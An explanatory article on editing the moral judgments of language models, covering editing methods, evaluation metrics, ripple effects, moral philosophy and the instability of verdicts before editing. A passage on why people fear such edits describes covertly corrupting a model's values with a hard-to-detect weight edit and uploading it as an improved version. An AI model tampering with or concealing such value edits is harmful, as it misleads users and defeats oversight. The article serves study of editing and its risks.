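# Editing the moral judgments of language models, and how the edits carry over to other cases

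## What it means to edit a moral judgment

Model editing is a family of techniques for changing a trained language model's answers about one chosen matter without retraining it from scratch. Researchers developed it for facts, such as updating the model's answer when a new prime minister takes office. Since about 2024, a few groups have tried the same techniques on moral judgments, for example to make a model call an act permissible that it used to call wrong.

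A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. It produces longer answers by repeating this step, adding each chosen token to the text. It answers moral questions the same way. For example, a model given the words "Breaking a promise to meet a friend, in order to help an injured stranger, is" might assign a probability of 0.4 to "wrong", 0.1 to "permissible" and the rest to other words. The model's verdict is the answer it outputs, in this case "wrong". An edit is a deliberate, targeted change to the model's verdict, such as making it answer "permissible" instead.

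Whether an edit has worked depends on how strict the test is. In *Editing Large Language Models*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2023) count an edit as successful only if the new answer becomes the most probable of all. One test in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) requires only that the new answer become more probable than the old one. If an edit raised the probability of "permissible" to 0.3 and lowered that of "wrong" to 0.2, but "understandable" stood at 0.35, the edit would pass the looser test and fail the stricter one.

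A verdict in this sense need not be a belief, so editing one need not change the model's mind. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, point out that editing in practice replaces one output for a prompt with another, whereas philosophers who study belief revision consider an agent that keeps all its beliefs consistent. A model learns from text by many authors and may only simulate whichever author the context suggests. If so, "wrong" in a prompt styled after a strict moralist and "permissible" in one styled after an ambulance driver would not contradict each other, and nobody could say whose opinion an edit had changed. Or the model may resemble a database, which its builders are responsible for keeping consistent. However, developers usually train models further on human feedback, which rewards truthful and non-contradictory answers. Some philosophers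 think this is enough for a model to have beliefs of its own, but Hase and colleagues leave the question open.

A model can express 80% confidence by giving an answer a probability of 0.8, or by writing "I am 80% sure" with a probability near 1. An edit aimed at the first may not change the second, so a model could give "permissible" a probability of 0.95 in the promise case and then write that the question is hard.

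### From Delphi to edited verdicts

Researchers tried to get moral judgments from language models before they tried to edit those judgments. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) trained a model, Delphi, on 1.7 million crowdsourced judgments about everyday situations. On new situations from the same collection, Delphi gave the expected judgment 92.8% of the time, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3, then a leading general model. It also responded correctly to small changes in wording that matter morally. For example, it judged killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child acceptable, and killing a bear to please a child wrong. Delphi was meant to predict what people would judge, which may or may not be right, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge pervasive biases and inconsistencies in its answers.

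Training of this sort shapes many verdicts at once. The idea of changing one answer without affecting the others came from research on editing facts, which began around 2020 and grew quickly after two methods, ROME and SERAC, appeared in 2022. Hase and colleagues count at least 17 papers on model editing in 2023 alone. Research on moral editing came later and on a much smaller scale. *CounterMoral* (Ripa and Davies, 2026), which reports research completed in 2024, introduced a set of moral edits for comparing existing methods. *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) introduced a similar benchmark, BehaviorBench, for AI agents, which are models that choose actions.

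### Ways of changing a verdict

Locate-and-edit methods rewrite a small part of the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine its output. ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) is the usual example. To find where to edit, Meng and colleagues ran a model on sentences such as one about the location of the Space Needle, then ran it again with random noise added to the name, so that it no longer answered "Seattle". They then restored the internal state at one position and one layer at a time to see which restorations brought the answer back. Over 1,000 factual statements in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, they found a cluster of decisive states in the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name, chiefly in the feed-forward modules (the part of each layer that processes every token separately). ROME treats one such module as a lookup table with the subject as the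 key. It computes a change to a single matrix that attaches a new value to that key and alters the other entries as little as possible. For the promise case, the key would be the phrase that describes the act. The change is permanent and is present in every copy of the edited model.

Fine-tuning trains the model on the prompt and the wanted answer, adjusting the weights step by step until that answer becomes probable. The training can adjust all the weights or, to limit the damage, a single layer. The change is permanent unless someone has kept the old weights. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a variant that leaves the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices, called an adapter. According to Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, these matrices amount to about 1% of the model's size, and LoRA usually needs hundreds of examples, whereas ROME needs one. The adapter can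 be removed, and Ripa and Davies see this as a way to give one model different moral outlooks for different situations.

SERAC, the system introduced in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022), keeps a list of edits outside the model and leaves the model's weights unchanged. When a prompt arrives, a small network called the scope classifier estimates, for each stored edit, the probability that the prompt falls under it. If the highest estimate reaches 0.5, a second small network answers in light of that edit; otherwise the original model answers. An entry can specify a sentiment instead of a fact. With "Topic: vaccines, Sentiment: positive" on the list, a small chatbot that had voiced distrust of vaccines began to praise them. An entry for the promise case would likewise change the verdict until the entry was deleted, and it would also affect any other questions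 the classifier assigned to it.

In-context editing puts the new judgment in the prompt before the question. For example, the prompt might include the sentence "Breaking a promise to meet a friend, in order to help an injured stranger, is permissible." The method IKE (In-Context Knowledge Editing) adds worked examples of how to apply such a statement, while Huang and colleagues used the statement alone. The model's weights do not change, and the effect lasts only as long as the text stays in the prompt. This method takes the least effort, and anyone who can write a prompt can use it, but Yao and colleagues found that the added text often changes answers to unrelated questions.

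Steering changes the activations, the intermediate numbers that a model computes afresh for each prompt. A common method is to record the activations on two contrasting sets of prompts, subtract one average from the other, and add the difference (the steering vector) at some layer while the model runs. The weights don't change, so the old behavior returns when the operator stops adding the vector. Steering differs from the other methods here because a vector that points from "wrong" toward "permissible" contains nothing about promises or strangers. Unless the operator restricts it, it affects every answer the model gives while the vector is being added, which makes it an imprecise way to edit one case.

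### Three tests from factual editing

The stock example of a factual edit concerns the Eiffel Tower. On the project page for ROME, Meng and colleagues describe changing a few weights of the model GPT-J so that it places the tower in Rome. Three questions then arise. Does the model now answer "Rome" to the very sentence used for the edit? Does it also do so when the question comes in other words? And have the other sights of Paris stayed where they were? Researchers call the corresponding measures reliability, generalization and locality. Write f for the model before the edit, f\* for the model after it, x for the edited prompt and y for the wanted answer. In the definitions of Yao and colleagues:

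- Reliability is the share of edits for which the most probable answer of f\* to x is y.
- Generalization is the share of prompts equivalent to x, such as rephrasings, for which the most probable answer of f\* is y.
- Locality is the share of prompts unrelated to x for which f\* gives the same answer as f.

Edits are evaluated for reliability, generalization and locality, also called efficacy, generality and specificity. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025) lists these as the field's original metrics, and *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) still uses them as its core criteria.

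None of the three scores can substitute for the others. When Yao and colleagues fine-tuned one layer of GPT-J on a set of false facts, reliability was 99.9% and generalization 97.5%, but locality was only 1.0%, meaning that almost none of the answers that should have stayed the same did. On the same model and facts, ROME scored 99.8%, 86.6% and 93.6%, respectively. The locality score also depends on which "unrelated" prompts are tested. Meng and colleagues warn that prompts drawn at random from all possible facts reveal little of the damage, because an edit is most likely to affect answers about subjects similar to the one edited. After an edit to Pierre Curie's profession, for instance, a prompt about another physicist is a better test.

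Generalization is the least settled of the three terms. By the definition above, an edit generalizes if it survives rephrasing. Meng and colleagues expect more: a model that has learned the tower's new location should give a route to Rome when asked how to get to the tower from Berlin. Mitchell and colleagues likewise include an edit's logical consequences in its scope, so a model with a new answer to "Who is the UK PM?" should also answer correctly when asked which country that person governs. Yao and colleagues object that many test rephrasings change only a word or two, and they propose a separate measure, portability, for the wider effects. A high generalization score by itself may therefore show little more than that the edit still holds when a few words are replaced with synonyms.

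In the promise case, the edit is reliable if the model answers "permissible" to the exact sentence edited. It generalizes if the model gives the same answer when the facts are reworded, for example as "failing to turn up for a friend as promised, because someone hurt needed help". To test locality, one might check that the model still judges it wrong to break the same promise in order to watch television.

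### From facts to morals

Factual editing represents a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Eiffel Tower, is in, Paris). The first two parts become the prompt, and the edit replaces the third. Ripa and Davies used the same form for moral judgments, with an action, a verb and a judgment as the three parts. One of their edits replaces "reliability" with "self-rigidity" in "Keeping promises demonstrates reliability". They had GPT-4 generate more than 1,200 such templates, divided among four ethical frameworks (general theories of right action). The frameworks are deontology, which is based on rules and duties; utilitarianism, based on the welfare produced; virtue ethics, based on character; and care ethics, based on relationships and the needs of others.

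Moral edits resemble factual edits less closely than their shared notation suggests. The Eiffel Tower cannot be in both Paris and Rome, but keeping promises can show both reliability and rigidity. In one of the utilitarian templates, funding wildlife conservation "protects biodiversity" before the edit and "protects tourism" after it. Both may well be true, and neither is a judgment about whether the funding is right. A model that adopts this edit has learned a new association with an action but has not reversed a moral judgment. An edit from "wrong" to "permissible" is a clearer case of reversal, because an action cannot be both.

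Huang and colleagues use the triple in two ways. To edit a judgment, they put a behavior in the first part and its moral evaluation in the last, as in (breaking the promise to help the stranger, is, wrong). To edit a behavior, they put a scenario in the first part and the agent's action in the last. In the promise case, the scenario would begin "You have promised to meet a friend, and on the way you find an injured stranger", and the edit would replace "walk on" with "stop and help".

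These are different interventions, and success at one does not guarantee the other. A permissible act is one that a person may do or leave undone, so a perfectly consistent agent could accept the new verdict and still walk on to meet the friend. An agent might also stop to help while its verdict on breaking promises stayed the same.

### Why people want such edits, and why others fear them

The simplest reason to edit a model's moral judgments is to correct a bad verdict without changing the others. Ripa and Davies add that norms change over time and differ between cultures. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of shaping a model's values, requires fresh human ratings for each new set of norms, while an edit would be quick and cheap enough to repeat.

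Their own edits mostly go the other way, from a conventional judgment to an odd one (for example, that cheating on an exam illustrates "creativity"). They reason that models already answer fairly ethically, so making their answers less conventional is the harder test, and a method that passes it should also manage the edits people really want. That inference is doubtful because, as Hase and colleagues note from earlier work on factual editing, inserting a falsehood into a model has proved easier than correcting a mistake, and the same may well be true of moral edits.

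The same asymmetry raises concerns about deliberate corruption. Meng and colleagues warned in 2022 that people could use direct editing to add misinformation or bias. Huang and colleagues report that they successfully edited agents toward both benevolent and harmful behavior. Youssef and colleagues worry most that such tampering is easy to do and hard to notice. People with little programming skill can use the main methods through free software libraries. A ROME edit changes one matrix, does not slow the model down, and leaves its answers to other questions much the same. Anyone can then upload the edited model to a public platform as an improved version of the original, and the platforms do not verify what has changed.

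## Which other judgments should change when one is edited

We can tell whether an edit has spread too little or too far only after deciding which other answers should change. Suppose a model judges every act in the table below to be wrong, including breaking a promise to meet a friend in order to help an injured stranger. An edit then changes its judgment of that act to permissible.

| Kind of prompt | Example | Should the answer change? |
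|---|---|---|
| Rewording | Failing to turn up for a friend as promised, because someone hurt needed help | Yes |
| Analogous case | Breaking a promise to meet a colleague, in order to help someone hurt in a road accident | Yes, unless some difference between the cases matters |
| Contrast case | Breaking a promise to meet a friend, in order to reach a sale before it closes | No |
| Principle | "One may break a promise to help someone in urgent need" | Probably, from rejecting it to accepting it, but other principles also fit the new verdict |
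| Unrelated case | Stealing a stranger's wallet on a train | No |

The rewording describes the same act, so a model that answered "permissible" to one version and "wrong" to the other would be inconsistent. But a fair rewording takes some care. "Failing to turn up" hints that the friend got no warning, which the original leaves open, so a reader who thinks warnings matter could reasonably judge the two sentences differently.

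The sale and the theft are also fairly easy to decide. Accepting help for an injured person as an excuse gives no reason to accept buying a cheap coat as one, and the theft involves neither a promise nor an emergency. The analogous case and the principle need more argument.

### Why like cases should get like verdicts

The argument for expecting the edit to reach the colleague has three premises:

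1. If two acts are alike in every morally relevant non-moral feature, they deserve the same verdict.
2. Breaking the promise to the colleague is like breaking the promise to the friend in all of those features.
3. Breaking the promise to the friend is permissible.

It follows that breaking the promise to the colleague is permissible, and a model that used to call it wrong should change its answer.

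A non-moral feature is one that people can describe without words like "wrong" or "unfair", such as the fact that someone is bleeding. Philosophers say that the moral supervenes on the non-moral, meaning that two acts cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some non-moral way. The British philosopher R. M. Hare argued that anyone who calls an act wrong is committed to saying the same of every act exactly like it, whoever is involved. He called this universalizability. If Tom may break his promise and Ben may not, something about Tom's situation other than his being Tom must explain the difference.

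Supervenience, which hardly anyone in this debate rejects, covers only acts that are alike in every respect, so it doesn't cover a pair of cases where one involves a friend and the other a colleague. The first premise extends to such pairs by requiring only that the cases be alike in their relevant features, and "relevant" can mean two things. If a relevant feature is whatever really makes a difference to the verdict, the premise is safe, but nobody can confirm that the two cases are alike without already knowing the right verdict on the colleague. If the relevant features are instead those on a list drawn up in advance (a promise, an injury, nobody else nearby to help), anyone can check two cases against the list, but the premise then implies that nothing off the list could ever matter, which is a much stronger claim than supervenience.

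In the promise case the gap looks small. Friendship, if it matters at all, probably makes the promise weightier, so an excuse that is good enough for a friend should be good enough for a colleague. But a short description may leave out that the meeting decides whether the colleague keeps her job, or that an ambulance crew has already reached the accident. A tester who expects the verdict to carry over has to write the case so that it rules out such details.

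The third premise is the edit itself, and the verdict on the colleague has to change only if the edited verdict is kept. The other two premises only rule out giving the acts different verdicts, so a person who felt quite sure that nobody should let the colleague down could accept both and conclude that the edit was a mistake.

### How context reverses a verdict

Adding a small detail to a description can overturn a verdict that seemed settled, and researchers have collected many such details. *ClarifyDelphi* (Pyatkin, Hwang and colleagues, 2022) introduces a system that asks a follow-up question about a situation, so that Delphi can judge it with more of the facts. For example, lying to a friend is wrong in general but may be acceptable if the lie protects the friend's life. Offering someone coffee is fine, but not if the person is a toddler. Judgments that further information can strengthen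 or weaken are called defeasible.

Pyatkin and colleagues trained the system to prefer questions whose possible answers would lead Delphi to the most different judgments. For each question, a second model wrote one answer meant to strengthen the default judgment and one meant to weaken it. The reward was the distance between the probabilities Delphi gave to "bad", "ok" and "good" after each answer. In a test on 500 situations, human raters could think of an answer that would weaken their own first judgment for 47% of the system's questions. When the second model supplied the answers, 25% of them changed Delphi's judgment.

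Rao, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *What Makes it Ok to Set a Fire?*, compiled a larger collection called δ-Rules-of-Thumb. It has 115,000 everyday actions and 578,000 contexts. Each context makes an action more or less acceptable and comes with a reason. For example, setting a fire is more acceptable at a barbecue and less acceptable as revenge. It is also less acceptable in a field of dry grass, "because it's likely to burn out of control". Some contexts change how acceptable an action is without reversing the verdict. A language model wrote the contexts, and human raters judged 85.9% of a sample to be valid.

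Collections like this provide ready contrast cases. Someone who had edited the verdict on setting a fire at a barbecue could use the revenge version to check that the edit had not changed that verdict too. The attached reasons would help in writing analogous cases, because they show which feature the judgment depends on.

However, that feature may not have the same effect in every case. Rao and colleagues found that vulnerability often makes an act worse. For example, taking advantage of people is less acceptable when they are vulnerable. But when asked for a context that would make offering people money less acceptable, their final model answered with offering it to someone who is financially vulnerable, which makes the offer better. The model may have learned a general link between vulnerability and wrongness and applied it where it does not hold, and an edited model could make the same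 mistake.

### Whether a feature always counts the same way

Jonathan Dancy, the leading defender of moral particularism, thinks that a feature that is a moral reason in one case may be no reason in another, or a reason on the opposite side (PhilPapers, *Moral Particularism*). He calls this holism about reasons. The opposing view, atomism, is that a feature that is a reason in one case must be a reason on the same side in every other (Donnan 2008, a handout on Dancy's work). For example, having promised to do something usually counts in favor of doing it. If the promise was to drive a getaway car, a holist can say that it counts for nothing, while an atomist has to say that it still counts but that stronger reasons outweigh it.

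According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, the most defensible version of particularism allows that some moral principles may exist but denies that sound moral judgment depends on them. On this view, principles are at best crutches, and relying on them can lead to moral error. The opposing position, generalism, holds that moral judgment does depend on a suitable supply of principles.

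A particularist can accept supervenience and still reject the argument about the colleague, because that argument relies on a list of relevant features that work the same way in both cases. The verdict on the colleague may well have to change, but a tester can only know this by examining that case in full. If software produced analogous cases by swapping new people and places into a template, its expected answers would not be guaranteed to be right.

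Generalists reply that the examples of shifting reasons don't involve ultimate reasons. Crisp (2007), in *Ethics without reasons?*, makes this objection to Dancy's examples and adds that some considerations seem always to count the same way. For example, the fact that an act causes suffering to a non-rational being, such as an animal, always counts against it. Crisp's reply handles the vulnerability example rather well. Exploiting a vulnerable person does more harm than exploiting someone secure, and a gift does a poor person more good, so in both cases harm counts against an act and benefit counts for it. Cullity and Holton (2002), in *Particularism and Moral Theory*, discuss an intermediate position, weak particularism, which holds that some considerations count for an act in one case and against it in another, while others always count the same way. Generalists can also accept that reasons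 shift and write the conditions into the principle, for example "keep your promises, unless what you promised was itself wrong".

The generalist reply is of limited use for testing edits, because case descriptions mention promises, friends and accidents, which are seldom anyone's ultimate reasons. Even if Crisp is right that suffering always counts against an act, two cases that both contain a promise and an injury can differ in how much suffering they involve. It seems safer to have people judge each pair of cases than to infer the expected answer from the features the descriptions share.

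### One edit, several consistent revisions

Agreement about the colleague would still leave open how the rest of the model's judgments should change. Suppose, for illustration, that the model reaches its verdicts by weighing reasons, and that an act is permissible when the reasons for it weigh at least as much as the reasons against. An ordinary promise weighs 5 and an injured stranger's need weighs 4, so breaking the promise is wrong. At least three changes would make it permissible:

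- **Lighter promises:** every promise loses half its weight, so the stranger's 4 now outweighs 2.5.
- **Heavier emergencies:** every emergency gains half its weight again, so the stranger's need rises to 6 and outweighs 5.
- **An added exception:** the weights stay as they were, but a promise does not bind anyone while an injured person needs their help.

All of these give the expected answers to the rewording, the colleague, the sale and the theft. They come apart on other cases:

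| New test case | Lighter promises | Heavier emergencies | Added exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking an ordinary promise (5) to comfort a lonely neighbor (3) | Permissible | Wrong | Wrong |
| Taking a car without asking (5) to drive the injured stranger (4) to the hospital | Wrong | Permissible | Wrong |
| Breaking a solemn promise to a dying parent (9) to help the injured stranger (4) | Wrong | Wrong | Permissible |

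The edit consists of a sentence and a new answer, so it doesn't determine which column is right. That depends on why the editor wanted the new answer. An editor who thinks people worry too much about promises would want the neighbor comforted, while one who thinks people do too little for the injured would want the stranger driven to the hospital. A model that passed every test on the four cases in the first table could have made any of the three changes. Only questions about its principles, or further cases like those of the neighbor and the stranger, would show which change it had made.

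### Whether the verdict or the principle should give way

Moral philosophers have a standard method for resolving conflicts between judgments and principles, called reflective equilibrium, which John Rawls introduced in 1971. Brophy (2025) describes the method in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment*. A person starts from considered judgments, those reached calmly, with the relevant facts in view and without self-interest. The person then looks for principles that account for those judgments. Where a principle and a judgment conflict, the person may revise either, going back and forth until they fit together. New experience can reopen the process.

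In one of Rawls's examples, the principle that whatever the majority wants is just may look plausible, but it conflicts with the firm judgment that nobody may take away a person's freedom of conscience, so Rawls revises the principle. Norman Daniels later widened the method to include background theories from fields such as psychology and economics, which can count against a judgment. For instance, research on framing effects might show that people condemn an act only when it is described in certain words, which would be a reason to trust that verdict less. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) write in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* that some later versions of the method no longer sharply separate principles from judgments and consider beliefs at every level of generality.

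Suppose the edited model also accepts a rule that conflicts with the new verdict, that breaking a promise without the other person's consent is always wrong. Someone seeking reflective equilibrium would ask which of the two had better support, and might keep the rule and withdraw the verdict. An edit rules this out because the editor wants the verdict to hold whatever else the model accepts, so only the rule can change. This may be reasonable if the editor reached the verdict with care. But the edit gives the model no record of how anyone reached the verdict, and a malicious edit has the same form.

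Critics of reflective equilibrium object that different people can end up with different coherent sets of beliefs. Brophy reports the usual defense, that one can compare such sets as scientists compare theories, by scope, simplicity and fit with the evidence. One could compare the three revisions of the promise case in the same way. Simplicity would count somewhat against the added exception, though hardly enough to persuade anyone who finds the exception right.

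### Ripple effects in factual editing

Researchers who edit facts have worked out in more detail what else should change after an edit. Cohen, Biran and colleagues call the further changes that an edit implies "ripple effects" in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023). Their benchmark, RippleEdits, contains edits to 2,000 recent facts, 1,000 random ones and 1,000 about popular subjects. It tests six kinds of consequence, each with a moral counterpart. The factual examples below concern an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

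| Kind of test | What should hold after the factual edit | Counterpart in the promise case |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Prince is Carminowe's sibling | It is false that one ought to keep the promise here |
| Compositionality I (facts about the new answer) | Carminowe's profession is now the profession of one of Prince's siblings | If permissible acts deserve no punishment, this act deserves none |
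| Compositionality II (facts that lead to the edited subject) | The founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince, has Carminowe as a sibling | If this is what Anna did on Tuesday, what she did on Tuesday was permissible |
| Subject aliasing | Prince Roger Nelson has the same new sibling | The rewording gets the same verdict |
| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling | Keeping the promise would still show loyalty |
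| Relation specificity | Prince's mother is the same as before | The friend is still left waiting |

The moral counterpart of logical generalization is an inference that follows from the meaning of "permissible" alone. If breaking the promise is permissible, then nobody is obliged to keep it. A particularist and a generalist would agree on this, so it is a safer test than the colleague example.

RippleEdits has nothing like the analogous case, because changing one fact seldom changes similar facts. A model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome should still place the Louvre in Paris. Testers of factual edits choose similar subjects to check that the edit has not changed them. But moral edits most need to spread to similar cases, so a method tuned to do well on factual locality may do badly on the case of the colleague.

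Even edits to facts carried over poorly. Cohen and colleagues counted only successful edits, and only test questions that the model had answered correctly beforehand. Methods that edit weights averaged 38% to 66%, depending on the model, though their scores on subject aliasing never fell below 86.8%. With GPT-2 XL, ROME scored 26.5% on logical generalization and about 38% on each kind of compositionality. Stating the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", beat ROME by more than 10 points on GPT-NeoX and by 29 on LLaMA. These models date from 2023 or earlier and are far weaker than current ones, and ROME's scores rose with model size, so the exact figures are a poor guide to today's systems.

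When Cohen and colleagues examined failed tests, at least 68% of the failures in every setup were new wrong answers or evasions such as "unknown", and the rest were the model's old answer. If moral edits fail in the same way, a tester who only checked whether the old verdict had survived would miss most failures. Edits to facts about popular subjects also carried over much less well. With GPT-J, ROME scored 53.8% on logical generalization for random facts and 5.5% for popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest that this is because so many other facts depend on a popular subject. If moral judgments work similarly, a verdict about promises, which is tied to many other judgments, would be harder to edit consistently than one about an obscure point of etiquette.

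### When old beliefs contradict the edit

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *EVEDIT*, use formal logic to explain what goes wrong when an editor does not specify which old beliefs should stay. They use the term deduction anchor for the old beliefs that the editor holds fixed, and editing boundary for everything that follows from the anchor together with the edit. Write K for what the model accepts before the edit, E for the edit, A for the anchor and B(X) for everything that follows from X. Editing then takes two steps:

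1. Delete from K every statement whose negation is in B(A ∪ E).
2. Add E to what remains, and draw all the consequences.

Suppose the model accepts three statements: breaking a promise without the other person's consent is always wrong; the friend has not consented; and breaking the promise in order to help the stranger is wrong. The edit changes the last judgment to "not wrong". If the anchor is empty, the editor deletes only statements that contradict the edit on their own. The rule about consent and the fact that the friend has not consented therefore remain, and together they imply that the act is wrong, which contradicts the edit.

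In classical logic, any statement follows from a contradiction. If the act is wrong, then either the act is wrong or stealing wallets is permissible. If the act is also not wrong, then stealing wallets must be permissible. Liu and colleagues call this knowledge explosion. In the promise case, it would overturn even the judgment that theft is wrong, which the edit should have left unchanged.

Keeping every old belief that is individually consistent with the edit does not work either. The edit is consistent with either the rule about consent or the belief that the friend did not consent, but not with both. Someone has to choose which to give up, and logic does not determine which.

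Language models do not reason by strict deduction, so an edited model is unlikely to start recommending theft. Liu and colleagues expect the conflict to lower the model's confidence instead, because two incompatible answers cannot both have a probability above one half. To test this, they told models that one city was near another in a different country, then asked which country the first city was in. The models became less confident in their top answer, and the drop seemed larger in models that reason better.

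In morals, the theorem is a bigger problem for a model that follows strict rules than for one that weighs reasons. A rule without exceptions, like the one about consent, contradicts the edit. But the principle "having promised is a reason to keep the promise" is compatible with the edit because a stronger reason can outweigh it, so there is no contradiction from which everything would follow.

As a remedy, Liu and colleagues propose editing with a description of an event that would make the new fact true, since the description gives some indication of what else has changed. When they put such descriptions in the prompt of LLaMA2-7B-Chat, its answers to related questions scored 0.739 for consistency with the edit. The unedited model scored 0.347, and the model scored 0.344 after ROME had edited in facts drawn from the same description. The natural counterpart for a moral edit is a stated reason.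 "Permissible, because a serious injury matters more than a social engagement" would at least count against halving the weight of every promise.

### Comparison with an ideal reasoner

Hase and colleagues, who mention moral values among the things that editing might one day control, describe several further problems with treating an edit as a revision of beliefs. All of these problems apply to moral edits too. If a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, the edit does not determine whether both are American, both Canadian, or both something else. The three revisions of the promise case raise the same difficulty. What a model should conclude also depends on what it already believes, and testers rarely check those beliefs. An edit usually comes without a source, so the model cannot judge how far to trust it.

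Hase and colleagues also measured how far an edited model falls short of an ideal reasoner. They trained a small language model, with 83 million weights, on simple sentences about an invented world in which some facts make others likely. Where people studied, for instance, affects their probable occupation. A separate statistical model counted the facts in the same sentences, and from these counts it could compute exactly what someone following the rules of probability should believe after each edit. For an occupation, the formula is:

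p(occupation) = Σ p(occupation | school) × p(school), summed over all schools.

Suppose 10% of one school's graduates become politicians and 70% of another's do. An edit raises the probability that a person attended the second school from 0 to 0.95 and lowers the probability that they attended the first from 1 to 0.05. The probability that the person is a politician should then rise from 0.10 to 0.95 × 0.70 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.67.

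The edited language model gave the new answer to the edited sentence essentially every time, and its answers about other people hardly changed. But when the edit should have changed a related fact about the same person, such as their occupation, the model was right only 1% of the time. In one example, the edit changed the model's answer about which university a writer had attended, but the model still did not accept the same sentence with the words "is true" added. Hase and colleagues caution that the model was small and had not learned what words like "and" and "not" mean, so a larger one might do better.

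One could treat a moral edit the same way, as evidence about which of the model's principles needs changing. A reasoner who found the three revisions of the promise case equally likely would be certain that breaking the promise to the colleague is permissible, since it is permissible under all three. The reasoner would assign a probability of one third to each of the claims that comforting the neighbor, taking the car and breaking the solemn promise are permissible, because each act is permissible under only one revision. For these three cases, a tester should therefore expect the model's confidence to shift partially rather than its verdict to change.

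It is hard to say where the starting probabilities would come from. Hase and colleagues could count sentences about an invented world, but counting sentences can't show how likely it is that promises matter less than people think. Asking people might not help either. Hase and colleagues note that even on factual questions, people's judgments about what follows from what sometimes split into two opposed groups, and the average represents neither. Moral questions seem at least as likely to divide people this way.

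## How stable moral verdicts are before any edit

Unedited language models often change their moral verdicts when someone rewords the case or requests the answer in a different format. A researcher who edits a verdict and finds that some rewordings still get the old answer therefore needs to know how stable the verdict was before the edit.

Suppose an unedited model judges it wrong to break a promise to help a stranger, and gives the same verdict on 80 of 100 rewordings. On the other 20 it answers "permissible". After an edit, it answers "permissible" to the original sentence and to 70 of the 100 rewordings. The raw generalization score is 70%, but the old verdict held on only 80% of the rewordings, so the new verdict is 87.5% (70/80) as stable as the old one. This ratio is the baseline-adjusted score. Without it, paraphrase scores like those Ripa and Davies report for CounterMoral are hard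 to interpret.

The ratio can also overstate an edit's effect. The model already answered "permissible" to 20 rewordings before the edit, so an edit that changed only the answer to the exact sentence would still score 20/80, or 25%. Reporting the change as well helps. Here the share of "permissible" answers rose from 20% to 70%. Matching the old verdict's stability would have required 80%, so the edit achieved 50 of the 60 percentage points needed, or 83%.

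Both adjustments assume that the deviations are random. If 20 rewordings got "permissible" because their wording makes the act sound better, that wording should help an edit toward "permissible". All 30 failures would then come from rewordings that used to get "wrong", and none would be due to noise. A tester can check whether the deviations are random by looking at which rewordings failed, or by making edits in both directions.

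### Three reasons a verdict can change

| What changes | Example in the promise case | Should the verdict change? |
|---|---|---|
| Answer format | The question offers "no or yes" instead of "yes or no" | No |
| Irrelevant detail | The friend was waiting on a Tuesday | No |
| Relevant context | An ambulance crew has already reached the stranger | Possibly |

A model makes a mistake when it changes its verdict because of the answer format or an irrelevant detail, but it may well be right to change its verdict because of a relevant fact, such as the ambulance. Experiments often mix these causes, so a high rate of changed verdicts is not by itself evidence of bad judgment.

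### Answer format

In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever that diverts it toward one other person. In the footbridge version, the only way to stop it is to push a large person off a bridge into its path. In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) put both cases to four OpenAI models, starting with a prompt from an earlier study: "You know the Trolley Problem. Should I pull the lever?" The prompt also asked for a yes-or-no answer and the number of deaths.

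GPT-4o answered "yes" 14% of the time when the prompt named the trolley problem without describing it. It answered "yes" 100% of the time when Himmelreich described the case in full, and 99% when he asked whether pulling the lever was morally permissible. The original figure was low mostly because 69% of the answers were refusals or evasions. Counting these as opposition would badly misrepresent the model's verdict. The same mistake is possible after an edit, if a refusal is counted as the old verdict.

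The answers also varied by date. On March 5, 2026, GPT-4o answered "yes" to the original prompt in 30% of 1,000 requests. Nine days later, the same version answered "yes" to the same prompt in 14% of 100 requests. Himmelreich suspects a change in OpenAI's safety filters or other software around the model. Someone who had edited the model between those dates could easily have credited the edit with the difference.

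When GPT-4o-mini was given a full description of the footbridge case and asked "Should I push?", it never answered "yes", but it called pushing permissible 92% of the time. Those answers are compatible, since a permissible act is optional. Its trolley answers are harder to defend and seem to reflect a bias toward the word "yes" itself. In 100 requests with the original prompt, it said "yes" to pulling the lever every time, but it also said "yes" 91% of the time when "yes" meant leaving the lever alone.

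Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separates several causes of this kind of error, using 20 moral dilemmas and 1.35 million requests to ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families. A model with a settled view should say yes to "Do you approve?" when it says no to "Do you oppose?" If it doesn't, it may favor one of the words, favor the first or last option, or tend to affirm whatever the question proposes.

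To separate the word from its position, Huang also swapped the printed order of the options. Let d be the probability that the model endorses an act when endorsing it takes a "yes", minus the probability when endorsing it takes a "no". An unbiased model has a d of zero. Write d₁ for the value when "yes" comes first and d₂ for the value when "no" does. Then:

- word bias = (d₁ + d₂) / 2
- position bias = (d₁ − d₂) / 2

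For Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning off, d₁ averaged −0.91, so the model endorsed acts far less often when doing so required answering "yes". Most of this effect was a bias against the word "yes" (word bias −0.70), and the rest was a bias toward the option printed last (position bias −0.21). Together, these values imply a d₂ of −0.49.

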